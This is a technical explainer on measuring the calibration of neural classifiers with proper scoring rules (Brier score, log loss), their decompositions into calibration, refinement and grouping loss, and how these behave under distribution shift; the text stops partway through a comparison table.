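# Proper scoring rules as calibration measures for neural classifiers under distribution shift

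## What do calibration, a proper scoring rule and distribution shift mean?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Neural classifiers usually give a probability for every class. A doctor who reads "90% benign", for example, will order different tests from one who reads "55% benign", and the 90% figure helps her only if about nine in ten such cases turn out benign. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that no forecast scores better, on average, than the true probabilities. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it later classifies.

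### From raw outputs to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network produces one real number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every logit keeps the ranking of the classes the same but changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The scale of the logits therefore controls how extreme the probabilities are. Temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibrated networks, adjusts this scale by dividing all the logits by one fitted number.

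The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the classifier's confidence. Confidence can never fall below $1/K$.

The softmax formula does not guarantee that predictions made with a confidence of 0.87 are correct 87% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, meaning that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. However, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer architectures, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

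### Three definitions of calibration

Guo and colleagues ask that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 be correct. Writing $Y$ for the true class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, call this confidence calibration and describe two stricter conditions. Classwise calibration requires that, for each class $k$, a fraction $s$ of all cases where $k$ gets probability $s$ belong to $k$, whether or not $k$ was the prediction. Multiclass calibration applies to the entire probability vector. If an iris classifier assigns 70% to setosa, 10% to versicolor and 20% to virginica, the flowers that receive exactly this forecast should be split among the three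 species in those proportions.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a three-class model always outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0), while 60% of cases belong to class 1 and 40% to class 3. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives a probability of 0.4 to class 2, which never occurs, and 0 to class 3. Classwise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases in which classwise calibration holds for every class, but the predictions made with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. This happens because the classwise test pools cases where 0.4 was the highest probability with cases where another class had 0.6, and the errors in the two groups cancel.

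Even with only two classes, confidence calibration is a slightly weaker condition than the other two, although the survey treats all three as equivalent in that case. Suppose a spam filter gives equal numbers of "spam" and "not spam" verdicts at confidence 0.8. If 90% of the "spam" verdicts and 70% of the "not spam" verdicts are right, the pooled accuracy matches the confidence at 80%, but neither class is calibrated.

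### Reading a reliability diagram

Checking whether a forecaster is calibrated requires many forecasts. A network rarely outputs exactly the same number twice, so analysts group similar forecasts into bins. For each bin, a reliability diagram plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal.

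Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecast was between 40% and 49%. These forecasts were too low, so their point is above the diagonal. In the 20–29% bin, it rained on 7 of 31 occasions (23%), which puts the point just below the diagonal. When the horizontal axis shows a classifier's confidence and the vertical axis its accuracy, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a large gap may be based on only a few predictions.

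The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, each weighted by the share of cases in its bin. With $n$ cases in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf the average confidence. Applied to Hallenbeck's table, with the frequency of rain in place of accuracy and every forecast placed at the middle of its bin, the same sum comes to about 0.05, an average gap of five percentage points. The answer depends on the choice of bins, which is one of several faults of binned estimates.

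ECE has another weakness that would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a classifier ignores its input and always gives each class a probability of 10%. Whichever class it names, it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) report ECE because it is popular and intuitive, but warn that such an uninformative forecast achieves the best possible value. Rewarding useful probabilities requires a score on which this forecast cannot get the best value.

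### The Brier score and its three conventions

Weather forecasters ran into the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described colleagues at the US Weather Bureau who might find themselves "hedging", that is, forecasting whatever the verification system favoured instead of what they thought would happen. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and proposed the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome:

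$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability given to class $k$ in case $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if that class occurred and 0 otherwise. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for one that is certain of the wrong class. Brier's example was ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another would have scored 0.42 at best, by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time.

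Later authors changed the scale of the Brier score, so figures from different papers can mislead readers who don't check which convention each paper uses. Brier's original version sums over the classes, while another divides that sum by the number of classes. The top-label Brier score uses only the predicted class. It is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

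Suppose a ten-class model gives "cat" 0.6, "dog" 0.2 and each of the other eight classes 0.025, and the picture shows a dog. The summed score is $0.6^2 + (0.2 - 1)^2 + 8 \times 0.025^2 = 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.005 = 1.005$. Dividing by ten gives 0.1005. The top-label score is $(0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$.

| Convention | Picture shows a cat | Picture shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Summed over classes | 0.205 | 1.005 |
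| Divided by number of classes | 0.0205 | 0.1005 |
| Top-label | 0.16 | 0.36 |

One can convert between the summed and divided versions by multiplying or dividing by ten. There is no such factor for the top-label score, which is 78% of the summed score when the picture shows a cat and 36% of it when it shows a dog. (With two classes the confusion is milder: the divided and top-label versions both equal half of Brier's original, and many authors simply call that half the Brier score.)

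Ovadia and colleagues give a formula for the Brier score that divides by the number of classes, but the scores they report must be undivided sums. Across corrupted test images, they report median scores for an ordinary network of 0.425 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 0.733 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000. Divided scores could not exceed 0.2 on CIFAR-10 or 0.002 on ImageNet. Summed scores can be compared with the score of a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ classes, which is always $1 - 1/K$, or 0.9 with ten classes and 0.999 with a thousand.

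### Log loss

The other score in wide use is log loss, or negative log-likelihood, which is also what most neural classifiers minimise in training, under the name of cross-entropy. For one case it is

$$-\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability given to the true class. Papers normally average it over the test set, though the formula in Guo and colleagues adds up the cases without dividing. In the example above, log loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.51 if the picture shows a cat and 1.61 if it shows a dog.

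Log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the true class. If class 1 occurs, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same log loss, but the second gets a better summed Brier score, 0.06 compared with 0.08. The Brier score is bounded even for confident mistakes, whereas one case in which the true class received probability zero makes the log loss of an entire test set infinite. Ovadia and colleagues list one drawback of each score: log loss overemphasizes very small probabilities, and the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

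### Why an honest forecast wins

The standard reference on scoring rules is Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Turned round to match the Brier score, their definition runs as follows. Let $q$ be the true distribution of the outcome, and let $S(p, y)$ be the penalty for forecasting $p$ when $y$ occurs. The score is proper if

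$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[S(q, y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[S(p, y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. Under a strictly proper score, any forecast other than the truth costs something on average.

For a yes-or-no event the proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let the event have true probability $q$, let the forecast be $p$, and score only the probability of "yes" (half of Brier's original sum). With probability $q$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1 - p)^2$; with probability $1 - q$ it does not, and the penalty is $p^2$. The expected score is therefore

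$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast $p$. The term $(p - q)^2$ is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. With more than two classes, the same identity holds for each class, and summing over classes gives the general result. Similar algebra applied to groups of cases splits the score into a calibration term and a refinement term.

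Absolute error looks like an equally sensible penalty, but it fails the test. The expected value of $|p - y|$ is

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1 - 2q),$$

a straight line in $p$. If $q$ is above one half the line slopes downwards, and the best forecast is $p = 1$; if $q$ is below one half, the best forecast is $p = 0$. With $q = 0.7$, honesty costs 0.42 and false certainty only 0.30. A forecaster graded this way learns to round everything to 0 or 1, which destroys the information the probabilities were meant to carry. Brier assured his colleagues that under his own score, anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it would be fooling nobody but himself.

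Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest forecast does as well as any other, but so does every forecast with the same top class. A model can move its confidence in that class from 0.51 to 0.99 without changing its accuracy. Log loss, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. Both are instances of a general theorem that, apart from technical conditions, every proper score derives from a convex function of the forecast, and every such function yields a proper score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this theorem back to work by McCarthy in 1956.

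The top-label Brier score is strictly proper for the probability that a prediction is right once the predicted class is fixed, but it is not proper for the full probability vector. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are (0.5, 0.5, 0). A forecast that matches these probabilities has an expected top-label score of 0.25. The forecast (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) predicts the impossible class and is always wrong, yet its low confidence gives it a better (lower) score of $0.34^2$, or about 0.12.

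### Kinds of distribution shift

Properness concerns the expected score under whatever distribution generates the test cases. That distribution need not resemble the training data, and in practice it often does not. $P(x, y)$ denotes the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A typical case is a model trained on daytime photographs and used at night. The class proportions $P(y)$ may also change while each class looks the same as before, as when a diagnostic model moves from a specialist hospital to a general clinic where far fewer patients are ill. Calibrated probabilities make this change fairly easy to handle if the new proportions are known. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a two-class model trained on balanced data and used where positives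 are four times as common as negatives. The threshold for calling a case positive should then drop from 0.5 to 0.2. The hardest change to handle is in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label. If a bank tightens its definition of a risky loan, the correct label for the same application form can change, and this change can't be detected from the form alone.

An input may also belong to none of the model's classes, as when a model trained only on animals and vehicles is shown a house number. No label is correct for such an input, so neither accuracy nor the ordinary Brier score applies, and Ovadia and colleagues instead check whether the model's confidence falls.

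Researchers who want to control the amount of shift usually use artificial corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of distortion (noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The same severity level may be much harder for one corruption than for another, since fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Ovadia and colleagues classify these corruptions as covariate shift, which is a little loose, since a heavily blurred photograph may no longer contain the evidence that justified its label.

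An adversarial perturbation is also a change to the input, but an attacker chooses it to make a particular classifier do badly. Given an image $x$, the attacker searches for the addition $\delta$, no larger than a small limit $b$, that reduces the classifier's performance most. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average performance over distortions that don't depend on the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance over perturbations within the limit.

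## How does the Brier score split into calibration and refinement?

For an event with true probability $q$, the expected Brier score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term penalizes the forecast for differing from $q$, and the second is a term that no forecast can reduce. We don't know $q$ for the cases in a test set, but we can group cases that received the same forecast and use the observed frequency in each group instead. The first term then becomes the calibration term, and the second becomes the refinement term.

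### Grouping equal forecasts

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, so its accuracy is 80% and it is overconfident in this group. It makes the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right, so its accuracy is 60%, which matches its confidence.

At confidence 0.9, a right prediction adds $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$ to the top-label Brier score and a wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At confidence 0.6 the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The average is

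$$\frac{48 \times 0.01 + 12 \times 0.81 + 24 \times 0.16 + 16 \times 0.36}{100} = \frac{19.8}{100} = 0.198.$$

To split this number, let group $g$ hold a share $w_g$ of the cases, all with forecast $p_g$, and let $o_g$ be the fraction of them in which the event happened (here, the event is that the prediction was right). Within the group, a fraction $o_g$ of the cases cost $(1-p_g)^2$ each and the rest cost $p_g^2$, so the average cost is

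$$o_g(1-p_g)^2 + (1-o_g)p_g^2 = (p_g - o_g)^2 + o_g(1-o_g).$$

Averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (p_g - o_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, o_g (1 - o_g)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

This split is an identity that holds wherever the data came from, provided every case in a group has exactly the same forecast. Real networks rarely produce identical forecasts, so in practice the terms have to be estimated.

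In the example, the calibration term is $0.6 \times (0.9-0.8)^2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.006$. The refinement term is $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.192$. They add up to the Brier score of 0.198, and refinement accounts for 97% of it.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) divides forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Refinement depends only on the sorting. It is also the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the bins can reach, because the mean of a set of outcomes is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. If the classifier had assigned 0.8 to its first group instead of 0.9, its score would have been 0.192.

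Their example is a place where it rains every other day. The scores below count only the probability of rain, so each is half of Brier's original sum.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 75/25 forecaster separates wet days from dry days perfectly but assigns them the wrong probabilities. The 50/50 forecaster assigns the right probability to a bin that mixes wet and dry days, so changing that probability can't improve its score.

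Correcting the forecasts after the fact is easy because the frequencies are known by then. Foster and Hart's main result is that a forecaster can also correct them as the data arrive. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast lowers the long-run Brier score by the full calibration term, for any sequence of rainy and dry days.

### Uncertainty and resolution

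A refinement term of 0.192 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a classifier that can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones and gives all of them the same confidence. Let $\bar{o} = \sum_g w_g o_g$ be the overall frequency of the event. The average of $o_g^2$ over the groups equals $\bar{o}^2$ plus the variance of the $o_g$, so

$$\sum_g w_g\, o_g(1-o_g) = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) - \sum_g w_g (o_g - \bar{o})^2,$$

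and the Brier score takes its three-term form:

$$\text{BS} = \text{calibration} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (o_g - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

The classifier in the example is right 72 times out of 100. Its uncertainty term is $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.2016$, which is the Brier score it would get with a confidence of 0.72 on every prediction. Its resolution is $0.6 \times (0.80-0.72)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.60-0.72)^2 = 0.0096$. Separating the two groups lowers the score by 0.0096, and miscalibrated confidence in the first group raises it by 0.006, so the classifier scores 0.0036 better than it would with constant confidence.

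Foster and Hart trace the two-term split to Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1972. In *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, Kull and Flach (2015) credit the split to Murphy's 1972 paper alone, and its extension to proper scores in general to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983). Murphy introduced the three-term form in 1973. In 1972 the two terms were called reliability and resolution, and "resolution" meant what is now called refinement, where lower is better. A year later Murphy reused the word for the quantity above, where higher is better.

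With the top-label score, the uncertainty term is accuracy times one minus accuracy, so it depends on the classifier as well as the data. It peaks at 0.25 for a classifier that is right half the time and falls to 0.09 for one that is right 10% of the time. With Brier's original score, the uncertainty term depends only on the class proportions, so it is the same for every classifier tested on the same data.

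Brier's original score is the sum of a yes-or-no score for each class, so it can be split class by class. Prati and Johari (2026) write the three-term form this way in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*. With several classes, there is more than one way to group the forecasts. Suppose half the cases get the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and half get (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and class 1 occurs in 60% of the first half and 40% of the second. Grouping by the probability of class 1 alone puts all the cases together. Class 1 occurs in half of them, which matches the forecast, so it adds nothing to the calibration term. Grouping by the whole forecast gives a gap of 0.1 between the forecast and the frequency of class 1 in each half, which adds 0.01 to the calibration term. Class 1 contributes 0.25 to the total score either way, so the finer grouping only moves 0.01 from refinement to calibration. Two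 papers can therefore report different but correct calibration terms for the same forecasts if they group them differently.

### The split for every proper score

Squares are convenient here but not essential. Let $S(p, y)$ be the penalty of any proper score for the forecast $p$ when $y$ occurs, and let $\bar{S}(p, q)$ be its average when outcomes follow the distribution $q$. Kull and Flach define two quantities from it:

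$$e(q) = \bar{S}(q, q), \qquad d(p, q) = \bar{S}(p, q) - \bar{S}(q, q).$$

The entropy $e(q)$ is the average penalty when the forecast is exactly right. The divergence $d(p, q)$ is the extra penalty for forecasting $p$ instead of $q$. A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative.

In group $g$ the outcomes occur with frequencies $o_g$, so the average penalty there is $\bar{S}(p_g, o_g)$, which by definition equals $d(p_g, o_g) + e(o_g)$. Averaging over groups gives the general split into a calibration term, which is the average divergence, and a refinement term, which is the average entropy.

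For the third term, imagine that every case had received the constant forecast $\bar{o}$. Its average penalty is $e(\bar{o})$. Calculated group by group, the same penalty is $\sum_g w_g\, d(\bar{o}, o_g) + \sum_g w_g\, e(o_g)$. Refinement is therefore $e(\bar{o})$ minus $\sum_g w_g\, d(\bar{o}, o_g)$, and

$$\text{score} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, d(p_g, o_g)}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{e(\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\, d(\bar{o}, o_g)}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

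Kull and Flach attribute this general three-term form to Bröcker (2009). For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ and $e$ is the Gini index, $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$. For log loss, $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$ and $e$ is the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \log q_k$.

The 100 predictions can be scored with log loss as well, again counting only whether each prediction was right and using natural logarithms:

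| Term | Top-label Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.0060 | 0.0266 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2016 | 0.5930 |
| Resolution | 0.0096 | 0.0235 |
| Refinement (uncertainty − resolution) | 0.1920 | 0.5694 |
| Total | 0.1980 | 0.5961 |

The two scores use different scales, so individual entries can't be compared across columns, but the balance of gain and loss within each column can. Under the Brier score, the gain from refinement exceeds the loss from miscalibration, so the classifier does better than a constant confidence of 0.72. Under log loss, the loss exceeds the gain and the classifier does slightly worse than that constant, even though both scores are strictly proper. The same ten-point overconfidence weighs more in log loss because it occurs near the top of the confidence scale, where log loss penalizes the 12 wrong predictions heavily.

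### Why ECE is not part of any such split

The ECE of the example is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$. ECE averages absolute gaps, while the calibration term of the Brier score averages squared gaps. ECE is not the calibration term of any proper score.

The average absolute error is not a proper score because it rewards overconfidence. Lowering the confidence in the first group from 0.9 to the correct 0.8 would raise the average error there from 0.26 to 0.32, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can't be one of its components.

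No proper score for yes-or-no events has divergence $|p - q|$. For a fixed forecast $p$, a score's expected penalty is $q$ times the penalty when the event happens plus $1-q$ times the penalty when it doesn't, which is a straight line in $q$. The entropy is this expected penalty minus the divergence, so if the divergence were $|p - q|$, the entropy would be a straight line minus $|p - q|$, which has a single corner at $q = p$. But the entropy doesn't depend on $p$, so its only corner can't be at 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and at 0.6 when $p = 0.6$.

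So subtracting ECE from a Brier score or a log loss doesn't give a meaningful quantity. The squared and absolute measures of miscalibration are still related, and if one is zero, so is the other. Foster and Hart note that, on the same groups, the squared measure is always at least the square of the absolute measure and, for yes-or-no forecasts, at most the absolute measure itself. Here that means $0.0036 \le 0.006 \le 0.06$.

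### Grouping loss

The refinement term can be high because the outcomes are hard to predict from the input, or because the classifier assigns the same confidence to cases it should treat differently.

Suppose that the 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 were made on 30 sharp photographs and 30 blurred ones. The classifier is always right on the sharp ones. Each prediction on a blurred one has a 60% chance of being right, and 18 of them are, so 48 of the 60 are correct, as before. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the classifier perfectly calibrated, but 0.8 is 20 points too low for every sharp photograph and 20 points too high for every blurred one.

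Kull and Flach separate the two causes by bringing in the true probability $q$ of each case given its input. Within a group, the average of the $q$'s is the group frequency $o$ (in the long run), and the variance of the outcomes splits into the variance of $q$ and the average of $q(1-q)$. For the Brier score this gives

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(o-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}},$$

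and the same holds for every strictly proper score with its own divergence and entropy. (They also divide the calibration term further, setting apart the loss that arises when the average forecast differs from the class proportions.)

The photographs have a grouping loss of $0.6 \times 0.2^2 = 0.024$. The irreducible loss is $0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.168$, which comes from the 30 blurred photographs and the other 40 cases, assuming that each of those 40 really had a 60% chance. The two losses add up to the refinement term of 0.192.

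However, the confidences and outcomes do not show this. If each of the 60 predictions had had an 80% chance of being right, the grouping loss would be zero and the irreducible loss would be 0.192, but the record would look the same, so reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score would not change.

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. Among people a calibrated classifier gives a 60% risk of cancer, 60% have cancer, but they may include one subgroup in which everybody is ill and another in which only 20% are. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is already as high as it can be when every forecast is on the same side of one half as the true probability, however far apart the two are. The photographs are another example, since naming a different class can't improve a prediction that has a 60% chance of being right. The paper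 also collects published passages with the mistaken idea that calibration makes individual probabilities correct, including one from a 2020 paper on recalibrating networks that defines calibration as a match with the "true probabilities" of being correct.

Calibration and grouping loss together equal $\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]$, the mean squared distance between forecasts and true probabilities. The irreducible loss is the same for all models on a given task, so a difference in Brier score between two models is a difference in their distance from the truth, apart from sampling noise. (This applies to the score for a fixed event or for all the classes. In the top-label version, the event being forecast changes with the predicted class.)

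Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Probability Estimation*, tested this on data where the true probabilities were known. They assigned each person in a set of face photographs a made-up disease with a probability that depended on age, then trained networks to estimate that probability from the photograph. Across the methods they compared, the Brier score closely tracked the squared distance between the estimated and true probabilities, while ECE did not.

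### Estimating grouping loss in real networks

Outside such constructed data, nobody can observe $q$ for a single photograph. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate its average over regions of similar inputs. They sort a network's predictions into 15 bins of confidence. Within each bin, a decision tree divides the cases into regions, using the features from the network's second-to-last layer. They fit the tree on half of the data and measure the accuracy of each region on the other half. If the regions within a bin differ in accuracy, the bin mixes cases with different true probabilities, and the variance between regions measures how much.

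In the photograph example, a tree that separated sharp photographs from blurred ones would produce regions with accuracies of 100% and 60% and recover the whole 0.024. A split on an irrelevant feature would produce two regions with accuracies near 80% and recover almost nothing. The method therefore gives a lower bound, because it doesn't measure variation within a region.

Two biases inflate the raw estimate, and the method subtracts an estimate of each. The first comes from sampling noise, because chance alone would often make the accuracy of two random halves of those 60 predictions differ by ten percentage points. The second comes from binning, which groups predictions with different confidences, such as 0.81 and 0.86. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected bound came close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too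 high.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the top-label Brier score. They used the ordinary validation images, corrupted images from ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-R. The ImageNet-C images were corrupted at the highest severity, either with a randomly chosen corruption for each image or with snow on all of them. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures. Two of the 27 networks, the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt Large and the older ResNet-152, show the range of results.

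| Test images | ConvNeXt Large: accuracy | Calibration | Grouping loss (at least) | ResNet-152: accuracy | Calibration | Grouping loss (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 78.3% | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed | 40.1% | 0.002 | 0.016 | 24.5% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| ImageNet-C, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 20.9% | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 27.8% | 0.082 | 0.020 |

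(Bias correction can push an estimate slightly below zero, although the true value can't be negative.)

On the ordinary validation images, no network had an estimated grouping loss above 0.003. On ImageNet-R, many reached 0.01 or 0.02, and ConvNeXt Large reached 0.055. The square root of a grouping loss is on the scale of probabilities, so at 0.055, even a perfectly recalibrated confidence would typically miss the true chance of being right by about 23 percentage points or more. Some of the variation follows the type of picture, as the networks did better than their confidence level would suggest on sketches and worse on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos.

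The snow results for ConvNeXt Large pose the biggest problem for anyone who relies on calibration measures. The model's accuracy fell by about half, but its calibration term improved from 0.015 on clean images to 0.002 on snow. Its grouping loss rose to at least 0.030, about 15 times the calibration term.

The language experiment used BART Large, a text model fine-tuned on five of the ten Yahoo Answers topics to judge whether a question belongs to a given topic. On new questions about those five topics, the model was 88.2% accurate, with a calibration term of 0.026 and an estimated grouping loss of 0.000. On the five unseen topics, accuracy fell to 71.1%, the calibration term rose to 0.091, and the grouping loss was at least 0.015.

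I trust the comparison between test sets more than the estimates of zero. An estimate of zero may mean that there is no grouping loss or that the tree found no useful split, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that an upper bound is still missing. Comparisons between networks are also less reliable than they look, because each tree uses the features of the network being tested, and richer features may make the same flaw easier to find. Still, the estimated grouping loss increased under shift for both images and text, and the increase was large for several networks.

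### What recalibration does to information

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also recalibrated every image classifier with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from old confidences to new ones. They fitted it on labelled images from the shifted test set, which are seldom available for a deployed system. On ImageNet-R, the calibration term of ConvNeXt Large fell from 0.029 to 0.000, and its estimated grouping loss went from 0.055 to 0.060.

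*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, a March 2026 preprint by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, explains this in general terms, starting from the information available to a forecast. For any amount of information, the expected score is the divergence from the best forecast possible with that information, plus the entropy that remains under that best forecast. Moving to more information adds a term for the value of the extra information. Applied first to the confidence alone and then to the full input, this gives calibration, grouping loss and irreducible loss. As they acknowledge, the proofs are standard, and Kull and Flach had the same three terms in 2015. The preprint adds an interpretation of grouping loss as the information about the label that is present in the input but missing from the confidence.

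This is literally true for log loss. The grouping loss is the mutual information between label and input given the confidence, or the average reduction in log loss that the input could still provide. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider two equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a classifier that predicts 0.5 for both. Its calibration term is zero, and its log loss of 0.693 consists of 0.368 grouping loss and 0.325 irreducible loss. Its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss.

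Recalibration computes a new confidence only from the old one, so it can't recover information about the input that the old confidence left out. At best, it replaces each confidence with the observed frequency for that confidence, which removes only the calibration term. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibration can also increase grouping loss, which stays the same if the recalibration is perfect or reversible and otherwise grows by the variation in accuracy among the confidences it merges.

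In the 100 predictions, changing 0.9 to 0.8 and leaving 0.6 alone keeps the two groups apart and lowers the score from 0.198 to 0.192. Changing both confidences to 0.72 also produces perfect calibration, but it merges the groups. Grouping loss then rises by 0.0096, which is all the resolution the classifier had, and the score rises to 0.2016, worse than the original 0.198. Isotonic regression can cause a milder form of this, because its fitted curve usually has flat stretches that map different confidences to the same value.

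Temperature scaling is reversible if one keeps the whole vector of probabilities, since multiplying the logits by the fitted temperature undoes it. But the original confidence alone does not determine the scaled confidence. The forecasts (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have confidence 0.6, but a temperature of 2 changes it to about 0.55 for the first and 0.46 for the second. Scaling therefore changes the top-label groups, so top-label grouping loss can rise or fall.

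To reduce grouping loss reliably, a model has to retain more of the information in the input, for instance by responding to blur. The irreducible loss is irreducible only for a given kind of input. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado extend the chain from the recorded input to the full state of the world, which splits the irreducible loss into a part due to facts that the input doesn't record and a part due to chance. Retaking the blurred photographs with a steady camera would probably remove some of the 0.168, but no processing of the original pictures could.

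## Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration. The score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, so a model can have a lower score because it separates cases better, even if its probabilities match the observed frequencies less well.

In a yes-or-no task where half the answers are "yes", a constant forecaster gives every case a 50% chance of "yes". A bold forecaster answers "yes" or "no" with 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, whichever answer it gives. The Brier scores for yes-or-no tasks in this section are half of Brier's original sum.

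| | Constant forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.01 |
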